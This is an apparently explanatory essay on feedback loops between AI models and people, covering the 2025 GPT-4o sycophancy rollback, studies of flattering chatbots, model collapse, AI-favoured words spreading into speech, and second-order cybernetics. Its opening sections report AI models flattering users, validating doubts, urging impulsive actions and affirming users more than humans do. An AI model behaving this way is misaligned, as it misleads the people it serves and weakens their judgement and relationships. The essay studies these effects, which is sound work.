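On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

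OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI sided with the users and released it. OpenAI had measured their reaction by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had rewarded much the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to win it would also pass the trial.

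This case is good evidence that approval can mislead a company at both stages, but weaker evidence about the clicks. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only the clicks. The feedback loop also didn't run for long, because staff noticed the problem over a weekend and changed the model's instructions that Sunday, before anyone had retrained it on reactions to the update. A subtler change might have lasted long enough to shape the next round of feedback.

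### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether sycophancy changes people as well as pleasing them. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an experiment described in the 2025 version, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

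A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore favour the model that made people less willing to reconcile, without intending that effect. The experiment measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. It also compared two models with each other, so it can't show what people would have thought if they had talked to neither model.

Feedback from real users supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average,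 though users who choose to rate conversations may be unusual. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and an immediate thumbs-up can't reflect that later regret.

Replacing users with automated judges doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that instructing a judge to reward supportiveness or courtesy can amplify sycophancy if the instructions treat validation and deference as signs of those qualities. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

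*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that avoids the problem of finding a baseline for people. It prevents training on human preferences from increasing how often the model agrees with users' stated views, and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what the training would have produced. Its baseline is the model before that training, which a developer can test directly. However, the correction does not remove sycophancy that the earlier model already had.

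### Can anyone measure von Foerster's rule?

Unlike penalties on preference shift, which concern what people want, the ethical rule von Foerster gave his Paris audience concerns what they can do: "act so as to increase the number of choices". He held that those who see themselves as part of the world can tell only themselves how to act, so ethics takes the form "I shall" and not "thou shalt". He therefore didn't intend the rule as a specification for machines or for other people. A company that applied it on its users' behalf would be departing from his view, but if the company claims to give people more choice, others should be able to check whether it does.

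Simply counting options doesn't work. Suppose the video platform's page has nine cooking videos and one football video, and the company adds 90 clips that nobody wants. The number of options rises tenfold, but everything else becomes harder to find. A better measure would be the chance that a visitor who wanted something could get it. With invented numbers for two possible goals:

| Page | Videos | Chance of finding a good cooking video | Chance of finding a good football video | Sum |
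|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90% | 20% | 1.10 |
| 90 unwanted clips added | 100 | 50% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Three cooking videos swapped for football | 10 | 85% | 70% | 1.55 |

The unwanted clips now count against the platform, and the swap counts in its favour even though the number of videos stays the same.

Researchers have been developing related measures called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens next. *AvE* (2020) proposed that machines could help people by increasing the control people have over their surroundings, without having to infer their goals. Empowerment is usually measured in bits. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight videos has three bits, and adding eight videos that nobody wants raises this to four. The simplest form of empowerment therefore fails the same test as counting options.

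*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a method that aims to empower people to reach "the desired states, not all states", using what their actions suggest about which states they may want. This would exclude the unwanted clips. But on the video platform, it might also exclude football for a visitor who has only seen cooking and never looked for anything else. If a platform has narrowed someone's behaviour, a measure that relies on that behaviour will underestimate what they have lost.

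*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) comes closest to von Foerster's rule. Its objective measures people's power to achieve a range of possible goals, not only the goals they have now, and combines this fairly across people and over time. The table above is a much simpler version of the same idea. The method needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, and someone has to decide which goals to include. For example, if "watching random clips" were one of the goals, the 90 clips would count as an improvement.

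*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to writing code. The assistant writes only the parts that a language model can easily predict and leaves the important design decisions to the person. It takes over work that was already predictable, whereas in performative prediction a system can do better by making people more predictable. Von Foerster's objection to turning people into trivial machines would therefore hardly apply to it.

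### Choices or baselines

The two approaches give different results for the visitor who came to love the drama. Under a preference-shift penalty, the change counts against the platform unless it would have happened anyway. Under von Foerster's rule, the change is acceptable as long as cooking videos remain as easy to find as before. Von Foerster's rule seems better for teaching. A good cookery course is meant to change what people enjoy, and it leaves them able to do more, but a penalty would count that change against the course.

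The rule is worse at detecting persuasion. People who talked to Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model became less willing to apologise to their friends, but a count of their options would show no loss because they still could apologise. The options that mattered were also outside the chat, where a developer would struggle to count them. A measure based on goals could detect the loss only if it included the goal of keeping a friend and modelled how false confidence leads people to act against that goal.

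Measuring choice has a practical advantage because the platform can do it without estimating what people would have come to like. It could ask volunteers to start from consenting visitors' pages and find, say, a football match or a beginner's cookery lesson, then record how often they succeed and how long they take. This test would immediately reveal the 90 unwanted clips, but not that a visitor who can find football in seconds has learned to despise it. To detect that, the platform would still need a comparison group of visitors on a simple feed. It would also need to ask people whether they welcome how they have changed, knowing that it may have influenced their answers.

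## Language models trained on a culture they have changed

Visitors who tell the platform how it has changed them do so in words, and language models now influence people's choice of words too. These models learn from huge collections of human text. People then use the models to write more text, some of which ends up in later models' training data.

Language models can influence later training data directly, through text they generate, or indirectly, by changing how people speak and write. Suppose a cook who posts on a video platform asks a chatbot for a script and reads it out. A model trained on the transcript learns directly from another model's text. If the cook improvises but says "delve" because chatbots use it so often, the transcript contains no model text, but a model has still influenced it. A company can try to detect and remove the first transcript, but the second is the real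 human speech it wants to collect.

### How much new web text comes from models

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web and ran the text through a program that detects AI writing. In the snapshot from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Many pages in that snapshot were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and among those published later, the share was 35%.

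Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random sample, so the 35% may not hold for all new pages. The detector also wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and its results differed from those of a commercial version of the same program on 4% of the pages that both checked. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any one page.

The share also depends on the kind of site. In the first half of 2026, it was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov. A company that wants less model-written text could collect more from universities and governments, but their writing covers a limited range of subjects and styles.

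Bestvater and colleagues also found that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency since 2023. Web pages alone can't show whether these words were written by a chatbot or by a person who had picked them up from AI. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) faces the same problem with academic writing. When its researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts, traces of the writers' native languages became much weaker. The researchers suggest that familiarity with model text might also change how people write unaided, but they did not test this.

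### Why rare phrases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes "model collapse", the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. One cause is that rare things drop out of the data by chance.

Suppose a collection has 100 sentences. Half of them use one common phrase, and each of the other 50 uses a different rare phrase. A simple model counts the phrases and writes 100 new sentences, choosing each phrase with a probability equal to its frequency in the collection. The next model trains on the new sentences, and so on. A rare phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in each new sentence, so the chance that it appears in none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the phrase isn't in the next model's training data and can't return unless someone adds text that contains it.

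The table shows how many of the 50 rare phrases remain in the training data, on average, under three policies.

| Round | Only the latest model's text | Half model text, half new human text | All earlier text kept, model text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 19 | 29 | 50 |
| 10 | 8 | 29 | 50 |

If the company uses only the latest model's text, every sentence eventually uses the same phrase. New human text prevents this because it keeps bringing back lost phrases. About 21 phrases are missing at any time under the second policy, but 100 sentences written by people would also lack about 18. The third policy works like the Pólya urn, which never loses a colour because every ball stays in it.

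### What human text corrects

Hardt proves a general result about such mixtures, in which human text is the stable signal. Let P* be the frequencies with which people choose each next word in a given context, and P(t) the model's frequencies after t rounds. A share λ of each training set comes from the latest model, and the rest comes from people. With unlimited data, the next model reproduces the mixture:

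P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)

Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's difference from human usage by λ. Even if 90% of the text comes from the model, 22 rounds remove 90% of the difference.

The difference still approaches zero if the human share shrinks over time, provided that the shares from all the rounds add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the original difference remains after t rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the difference never falls below half of its original size.

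Keeping all earlier text best protects rare phrases, but it also makes early mistakes much slower to correct. Suppose the company starts with one batch of text whose word frequencies are wrong, and adds another batch of the same size in each round. Removing 90% of the error takes about 125 rounds if half of every new batch is human-written, and more than ten billion if only a tenth is.

Hardt's equation leaves out the chance losses in the phrase example. If all the text comes from the model, λ is 1 and the equation predicts no change, but rare phrases disappeared in the example because each model was trained on only 100 sentences. The theorem therefore guarantees that average frequencies return to human levels, but not that every rare phrase survives in a limited sample.

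### From chatbots into conversation

Unscripted speech is better evidence of influence through people, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for such influence in podcasts. The 2026 version covers 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes, selected with software that recognises conversation and spontaneous speech.

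To find the words ChatGPT favours, researchers had several of its models edit older human texts and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5-turbo revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold.

The researchers then estimated how often podcasters would have said each favoured word if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. For this they used the synthetic control method:

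1. They selected comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, leaving out close synonyms of the favoured word.
2. They combined these words into a weighted average that closely followed the favoured word's use over the six years before ChatGPT.
3. They continued the same average after the release and measured how far the favoured word departed from it.

The results for "delve" were:

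| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed sample | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is the most convincing, because none of the 100 comparison words put through the same analysis departed as far from its own control. The rise in education podcasts narrowly missed statistical significance, and use in sports podcasts fell slightly.

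Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, and two became clearly less common. "Delve" rose and then fell below its old level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before. Repeating the analysis with various false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT showed almost no change.

Yakura and colleagues think people may have avoided "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. That would explain why its use fell below the old level instead of returning to it. But OpenAI's models had also changed, and GPT-5 puts the word into edited abstracts slightly less often than human authors do. People who copied newer models would also say it less, though probably not by 35%.

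Podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from an article or from one another, so the researchers also ran an experiment. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug". The researchers chose the synonym at random for each person. After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's choice of words.

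The experiment shows that a chatbot can cause people to use its words, but not that the effect lasts more than a few minutes. Participants described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so they had some reason to reuse words that had just worked.

People adopt words from each other about as much as they do from language models. The important difference may be that millions of people talk to the same few models. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a speaker connected to a large part of the population spread a word much further than an equally persistent speaker chosen at random. The word also reached people who had never spoken to the well-connected speaker.

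### How a small bias grows

People can adopt a model's errors as well as its words. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. It was more sad in exactly half of the groups. They trained a neural network on the answers, then had new participants answer, see the network's answer and decide whether to change their own. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with people in place of the network.

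| Stage | Chain with a network: "more sad" | Chain with only people: "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53% | 53% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65% | 55% |
| New people, before contact | 50% | 51% |
| New people, during contact | 56% | 51% |

The last row shows people's first answers, given before they saw the other answer to the same faces. In the chain with a network, the figure reached 61% by the final block of trials, so people had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the network.

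Both the network's answers and the AI label affected the result. The final figure was only 55% when the researchers told people that the network was another person, and also 55% when they showed people human answers labelled as AI.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers are "more sad" but they are otherwise random, always answering "more sad" matches them 53% of the time, while giving that answer at random 53% of the time matches them only 50.2% of the time. A network trained on random labels with this slight bias answered "more sad" every time, but a network trained on nearly accurate labels with the same bias did not exaggerate it.

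A language model that always gives its most likely answer would homogenise people's decisions, but one that chooses words in proportion to their frequency, as in Hardt's equation, would leave 53% at 53%. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, the business professor Sandra Matz makes the popular argument that language models homogenise decisions because they predict the most likely next word, which is average "by definition". Her argument holds only for the first kind of model.

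Chatbots may still be less varied than this ideal, because companies also train them on people's ratings. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that this training can reduce diversity. It also cites several studies in which people who wrote with a model produced more similar texts, even when they used models from different companies.

Feedback from a model can also improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people about as strongly, but they believed it had influenced them less.

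The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. People who had seen these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

Each of these experiments ended once people had adopted the bias. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people the first had influenced, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing.

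### Narrower knowledge and fixed beliefs

University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) warns of "knowledge collapse", in which the range of things people know shrinks because they get their information from similar models. It reports that even GPT-5, which gave the most varied answers of the models tested, provided at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search.

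*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the news, is more hopeful. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics and sorted the answers into about 70 million claims. They measured variety by the effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims count as 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, they count as only about 1.2. By this measure, most companies' models became more varied over three years. Variety was higher in models that could consult web pages, and lower in larger models than in smaller ones.

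The comparison with Google is a little unfair to chatbots if it is used to judge what people learn, because it included the top 40 pages on each topic and hardly anyone reads that many. Wright and colleagues also measured what models write, not what people know. They found that variety has increased, which is evidence against the simple story that each generation of models is narrower than the last, although better methods could be hiding some narrowing from feedback.

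The news article *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn* (Nield, 2026) describes a paper on customer service by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues, who argue that customers may gradually drop their quirks because service robots respond better to predictable people. Von Foerster would have recognised this as trivialisation that people impose on themselves. But the paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests of the idea.

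*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. In the mathematical model, one AI and many people estimate the same unknown number. The AI combines everyone's estimates, and people then treat its answer as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then combines their updated estimates again.

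The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person, and the weight each person gives the AI. Everyone becomes confident of a wrong answer if the product is above 1, and eventually reaches the truth if it is below 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above a tenth. A chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily exceed that threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people and systems tend to give each individual opinion less weight in a larger group.

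In one simulation, 100 copies of a language model played people who consulted an AI authority on a controversial topic. The authority had access to all their opinions. On each of four topics, the simulated people converged on a view close to one extreme. Since a language model played every part, the result may reflect how that model behaves more than how people do.

The real data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a new model version. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after version changes,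 but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues rightly call this early-stage evidence. A new version can change what people ask about in many ways, such as by handling some requests better or refusing others. The records also do not show that any new version learned from people an older one had influenced.

### An anchor that moves

In Hardt's equation, human usage (P*) stays the same whatever the models do, so it acts as an anchor that pulls every later model back. Yakura and colleagues conclude from their results that human language can no longer be treated as an independent anchor.

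A small change to the equation shows why this matters. In this example, which uses invented numbers, people use a word once in every 1,000 sentences and the first model uses it seven times. Half of each training set comes from the latest model and half from people. In the first case below, people's usage stays the same. In the second, it moves a tenth of the way towards the model's usage in each round.

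| Round | Model, if people stay the same | Model, if people move | People, if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If people's usage stays the same, the model returns to it. If their usage moves toward the model's, the two meet at 2 and stay there. Comparing the model with new human text would then show a perfect match, even though people use the word twice as often as before. Every level at which people and the model agree is a fixed point, as every percentage was for the visitor who watched only the recommended list. The starting values and the two rates of change determine which fixed point they reach.

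Hardt has a theorem for prediction in which the stable signal changes over time. It guarantees that, under moderate feedback, the effect of the first model fades. But the theorem assumes that the signal changes in the same way whichever model comes first. In the example, a different first model would have changed people differently, so the choice of first model would permanently affect both people and later models.

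Second-order cybernetics gives a reason to expect the anchor to move. Von Foerster's two observers shape each other, so he probably wouldn't have assumed that speakers stay the same while they talk to the model. But his theory doesn't give the "tenth" in the example or even predict the direction of the movement, since people who avoid a word because chatbots use it move away from the model.

In Brown and colleagues' version of performative prediction, human language could be part of the state that changes from round to round. Researchers would first have to decide to include it, which cybernetics helps with, and then use data to measure how quickly it responds to language models.

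For now, text written by models probably affects word frequencies much more than people adopting the models' vocabulary does. Suppose one abstract in 1,000 contains "delve". If authors used the word 44% more often, as podcasters did, the rate would rise to 1.44 per 1,000. If GPT-3.5-turbo revised a tenth of the abstracts and multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in those by 380, the rate would rise to about 28 per 1,000.

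But direct effects are also easier to prevent. A company can filter out much of the model text or collect from sites that contain little of it. It can't remove the words people have picked up from models without also discarding current human language. Companies should keep text from before November 2022 as a fixed reference point, but a model trained only on that text would know nothing about later events or newer ways of speaking.

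### Evidence that the circle closes through people

Researchers have shown that models influence people's words and judgements, and that models learn from human data. To show that these effects form a loop through people, they would have to trace one preference from a model into people's unaided speech, from that speech into a new model, and from the new model to people who had never used the first one.

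They could do this by extending the picture game. Half the participants would play with a chatbot that says "cup", and the other half with one that says "mug". A week later, the researchers would record everyone in ordinary conversation without a chatbot and train one small model on each group's speech. Each new model would then play with a new group, and the cycle would repeat. No model text would enter the training data, so any lasting difference between the two lines of models would have been passed on through people's speech. The researchers could then measure how fast the difference grew or shrank, a rate that second-order cybernetics does not provide.

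The podcast recordings would allow a more realistic but less conclusive test. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on unscripted episodes from before ChatGPT's release and one on unscripted episodes from the two years after it, and check whether the second used "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" more often. They would again need comparison words, because English also changes for other reasons.

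Even a clear result would show only that altered speech can alter a model, not that it has altered a commercial one. To find that out, researchers would need to know how much of a company's training data was produced by people after 2022, and how much of it the company had checked for model-generated text.

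## Designers and researchers as parts of the loop

A company that removes model-generated text from its training data has to decide what counts as human language, and its decision shapes the next model. Feedback diagrams usually leave out such decisions because they start with the data and target already chosen. Von Foerster borrowed a distinction from Gordon Pask that includes the people who make these choices.

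### Stating a purpose for the system or for oneself

In Pask's distinction, as von Foerster reports it, stating a system's purpose is a first-order stipulation and stating one's own is a second-order stipulation. Everyone involved with the video platform could do both:

| Person | Purpose stated for the platform | Purpose stated for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Increase watch time | Sell more advertising this quarter |
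| Engineer | Predict watch time accurately | Release a model that passes the company's tests |
| Visitor | Show good cooking videos | Get dinner on the table in half an hour |
| Outside researcher | Show whether the ranking narrows what people watch | Persuade the company to change it |

The platform could achieve everything in the middle column and still fail people on what the right-hand column lists. For example, if a visitor watches excellent cooking videos for 45 minutes and misses dinner as a result, watch time still goes up.

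Von Foerster drew a political conclusion from the distinction. He argued that people in a social system must be free to state their own purposes, because otherwise "somebody else will determine a purpose for us." He added that people who never state their own purposes can excuse themselves by saying they were only obeying orders. The platform's visitors cannot state a purpose, so its operators assign them one by counting every extra second in the log as a success. The engineers can say that management chose the target, and management can say that visitors chose it by clicking.

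Nest, which makes learning thermostats, gave a similar defence in 2014, when its chief executive said, "we're learning from your habits. So, we're not imposing anything on anyone." Fantini van Ditmar quotes this remark in *A Circular 'Smart' World* and questions its assumptions about people. Someone at Nest had decided which habits to record and how to interpret them. If a household keeps its home cold because it can't afford heating, the thermostat may treat the low temperature as a preference.

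### What a log or a study changes

Suppose the average viewer watches 90% of a two-minute recipe and 30% of a 20-minute talk about cooking. The talk leads if the platform logs seconds watched (360 to 108), but the recipe leads if it logs the share of each video that people watch. Both measures are accurate, but logging seconds gives cooks a reason to stretch their recipes, while logging the share gives them a reason to cut their talks. After a year of logging seconds, the platform might have few short recipes left, and its data would show an audience that watches long videos.

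Publishing a study can also change the behavior it measured. Suppose researchers find that the top position adds five seconds to a video's watch time, and half the visitors respond by ignoring the top video. The average gain falls to 2.5 seconds. A second team measuring the gain then would seem to refute a result that was correct when published. To check for this, the second team could tell a random half of its participants about the original finding, then measure the effect of position in both halves.

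Neither example needs a new theory of knowledge, because a performative-prediction researcher could add the cooks' or the readers' reactions to the distribution map. Pask's distinction is useful because it prompts people to ask whose reactions and purposes are missing.

### Negotiating the goal

Pask also developed an alternative to systems with a fixed goal. His conversation theory describes how two participants reach an understanding. He worked it out in the 1970s, largely by studying learning. *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management* (Wu and Or, 2025) reviews the theory as a basis for people and AI agents to build knowledge together.

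In Pask's theory, the participants talk on at least two levels, a lower one about how to do something and an upper one about why. To show understanding, one participant has to explain the topic back in their own way, which Pask called "teachback", rather than just say "I agree". The other checks whether the explanation works. Pask drew the resulting knowledge as an "entailment mesh", a network of topics in which someone can work out each topic from its neighbours.

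On the video platform, a conversation about the goal might go like this:

1. A visitor tells the platform's assistant that they want to cook more often.
2. The assistant suggests counting the dinners they cook each week.
3. It then displays two possible lists of videos, picks one and gives its reason. This is the teachback, and it exposes a misunderstanding, because the recipes it picked take an hour and the visitor has 30 minutes.
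4. The visitor and the assistant settle on dinners that take under 30 minutes, and agree to review the goal in a month.
5. At the review, the visitor has realised that they mostly want company while they eat, so they change the goal.

Suppose one list of recommendations leads to an hour of viewing and one home-cooked dinner a week, and another leads to 25 minutes and three dinners. The second list better serves the agreed goal of cooking more, even though it produces less watch time. In the first month, a "cook more" button in a settings menu could have the same effect as a conversation with the visitor about their goal. But the conversation also makes it possible to check what the visitor meant, and lets them change the goal later.

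The record of the review would help distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which was a problem for the penalties on preference shift. It would contain the visitor's reasons and show who first suggested the change. But an assistant trained to please could lead the visitor to adopt those reasons. The company could test for this by having the assistant open with different suggestions for comparable groups of visitors. If the groups ended up with different goals, the company would still be setting those goals.

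*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that people can have real conversations with language models because each contribution can change what follows, which does not happen when someone reads a book. By that standard, a ranked list is almost a conversation too, since skipping an item changes the next list. It does not meet Pask's stricter standard, because the system never checks why the visitor skipped.

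Fantini van Ditmar tried out this kind of design with a "smart" fridge. Participants exchanged text messages with the fridge on an iPhone while an audience followed on a screen. In one version, the fridge's messages came from a script written to treat the user as someone with experiences rather than as a set of probabilities. In another, one participant played the fridge's AI and another played its user, to explore the idea that algorithms are not neutral. Because people wrote or played the fridge's part, these sessions were a way to discover problems, not a trial of a working product.

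Language models could now play that part cheaply, but they would not make the two sides equal. A company that earns its money from advertising may refuse to let every visitor limit their use to 25 minutes a week, and conversation theory doesn't explain what should happen when one participant owns the system.

### Second-order cybernetics applied to AI

Several recent works apply second-order cybernetics directly to AI. One of them, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson's thesis on evaluating generative AI, treats evaluation as part of a loop that connects machines, society and individual people. The people who rate a model's answers bring their own norms to the ratings, and evaluators influence the results by how they word their questions.

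Johnson found that language models in 2022 often answered nearly identical questions differently. A model's answer to "How important is religion in your life?" could change if the question asked how unimportant religion was. Johnson therefore used about a dozen versions of each question and compared the distribution of the model's answers with answers from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands.

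The theory is right about an omission in the usual feedback diagram, which has an arrow for a model's score but none for the wording of the test. However, survey researchers already knew that wording matters, and they commonly address it by using several versions of a question. The thesis also goes too far when it argues, by analogy with quantum physics, that answers do not exist in a model until someone prompts it. While a model's weights and settings stay the same, each wording has a fixed distribution of possible answers, which evaluators can measure repeatedly without changing it. Publishing a benchmark does form a loop, because companies may train their next models to do well on it, but evaluators should keep that effect separate from the effect of wording.

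In *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) use the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to examine language models. Luhmann described a mind as thoughts that lead to further thoughts, and a society as communications that lead to further communications. Neither can put anything directly into the other. A sentence may trigger a thought, but the listener's mind has to produce it. Luhmann also held that observers have a blind spot, because they cannot examine a distinction while they are using it. Some systems can later apply the distinction to themselves, which he called "re-entry". Scientists do this when they ask whether their method of separating true from false is sound.

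In a feedback diagram, a model's output returns as data. On Luhmann's account, what returns is whatever people made of the output, so a chatbot's recipe will lead to different data if one reader follows it and another takes it as a joke. When logs omit regret, the idea of the blind spot suggests introducing another distinction, for instance by asking people whether they resented what they watched.

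Zönnchen and colleagues doubt that language models have re-entry. In their view, a model writes "Is this step correct?" only because the words are a plausible continuation. They argue that reflection has to come from outside, through users' feedback, political debate, new benchmarks and retraining. Newer systems make this view harder to defend. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes agents that monitor their own reasoning and detect when they are repeating an action, misjudging their confidence or drifting from the task. Such an agent can correct itself without retraining. Zönnchen and colleagues could reply that it still does not distinguish itself from its environment in Luhmann's sense, but then it is unclear what behaviour would show that a model did.

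Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, warns that AI could turn people into trivial machines, and argues that ethics should apply first to those who practise it. A company that followed this principle would examine what it rewards its own staff for before setting rules for its recommender. If engineers earn bonuses for raising watch time, they have a financial reason to put it ahead of a guideline about users' welfare. Staff pay affects every retraining of the recommender, but feedback diagrams omit it.

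Koering's remedy, a universal code of ethics built permanently into AI systems, is less convincing. Von Foerster thought people could prescribe ethical rules only to themselves. Visitors could also hardly renegotiate a permanent code. Koering recognises that societies disagree about what happiness, equality and justice mean, which is part of the difficulty.

Wu and Or propose a design for groups of people and AI agents. In the lower loop, each agent senses its surroundings, plans and acts. A higher loop monitors how well the agents are doing and can change how they work, for example by merging two of them or making them explore more. On the video platform, the lower loop would choose videos, and the higher loop might detect that all the lists had become alike and add some unfamiliar videos. Wu and Or call this second-order because the higher loop is part of the system it observes and changes.

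Control engineers have long built controllers that adjust other controllers, so the term "second-order" adds little here. The higher loop also has a target, but it leaves out whoever set that target. Another part of the proposal is closer to Pask. Some steps require approval from every agent with a stake in them. If the visitor were one of those agents, the company could not change the visitor's goal from dinners back to watch time without the visitor's consent. Wu and Or's work is a position paper, so this idea remains to be tested.

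### A stretched label and a shortage of methods

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts an ordinary neural network as an example of second-order cybernetics, because the network "observes" its errors through the loss function and changes its own weights in response. By this standard, the platform's model became second-order the first time the company trained it, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. The description also leaves out the person who chose the loss function, which the network doesn't change.

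The same work is more exact when it defines the simplest possible observer. Such an observer has inputs, outputs, more than one internal state, a rule for changing state, a rule for choosing outputs, and a boundary. Its outputs must also affect its later inputs. The example is a thermostat with the states "on" and "off". Cold air switches it on and hot air switches it off, whatever its previous state, so its history makes no difference. Von Foerster would have called it a trivial machine. The definition is clear enough to check, but it includes systems far simpler than those second-order cybernetics was meant to explain.

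Böhlen and Sujarwo (2020) argue in *Return to Bali* that first-order cybernetics succeeded in engineering, but second-order cybernetics failed to find "similarly effective procedures" for its social aims. They think this failure still hampers efforts to make AI socially responsible.

Böhlen and Sujarwo's own project is a partial answer. They worked in Central Bali, where Margaret Mead and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had done fieldwork in the 1930s. Local people filmed useful plants and named them aloud, and software turned the recordings into more than 50,000 labelled images of 26 plants and fruits for training an image classifier. When the researchers realised they had mixed up several species of bamboo, the local team found and filmed the right one. People who would normally have been the subjects of the study helped to make and correct its data. Böhlen and Sujarwo admit that the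 system falls short of what they intended, partly because the images don't record how people use the plants in cooking or worship.

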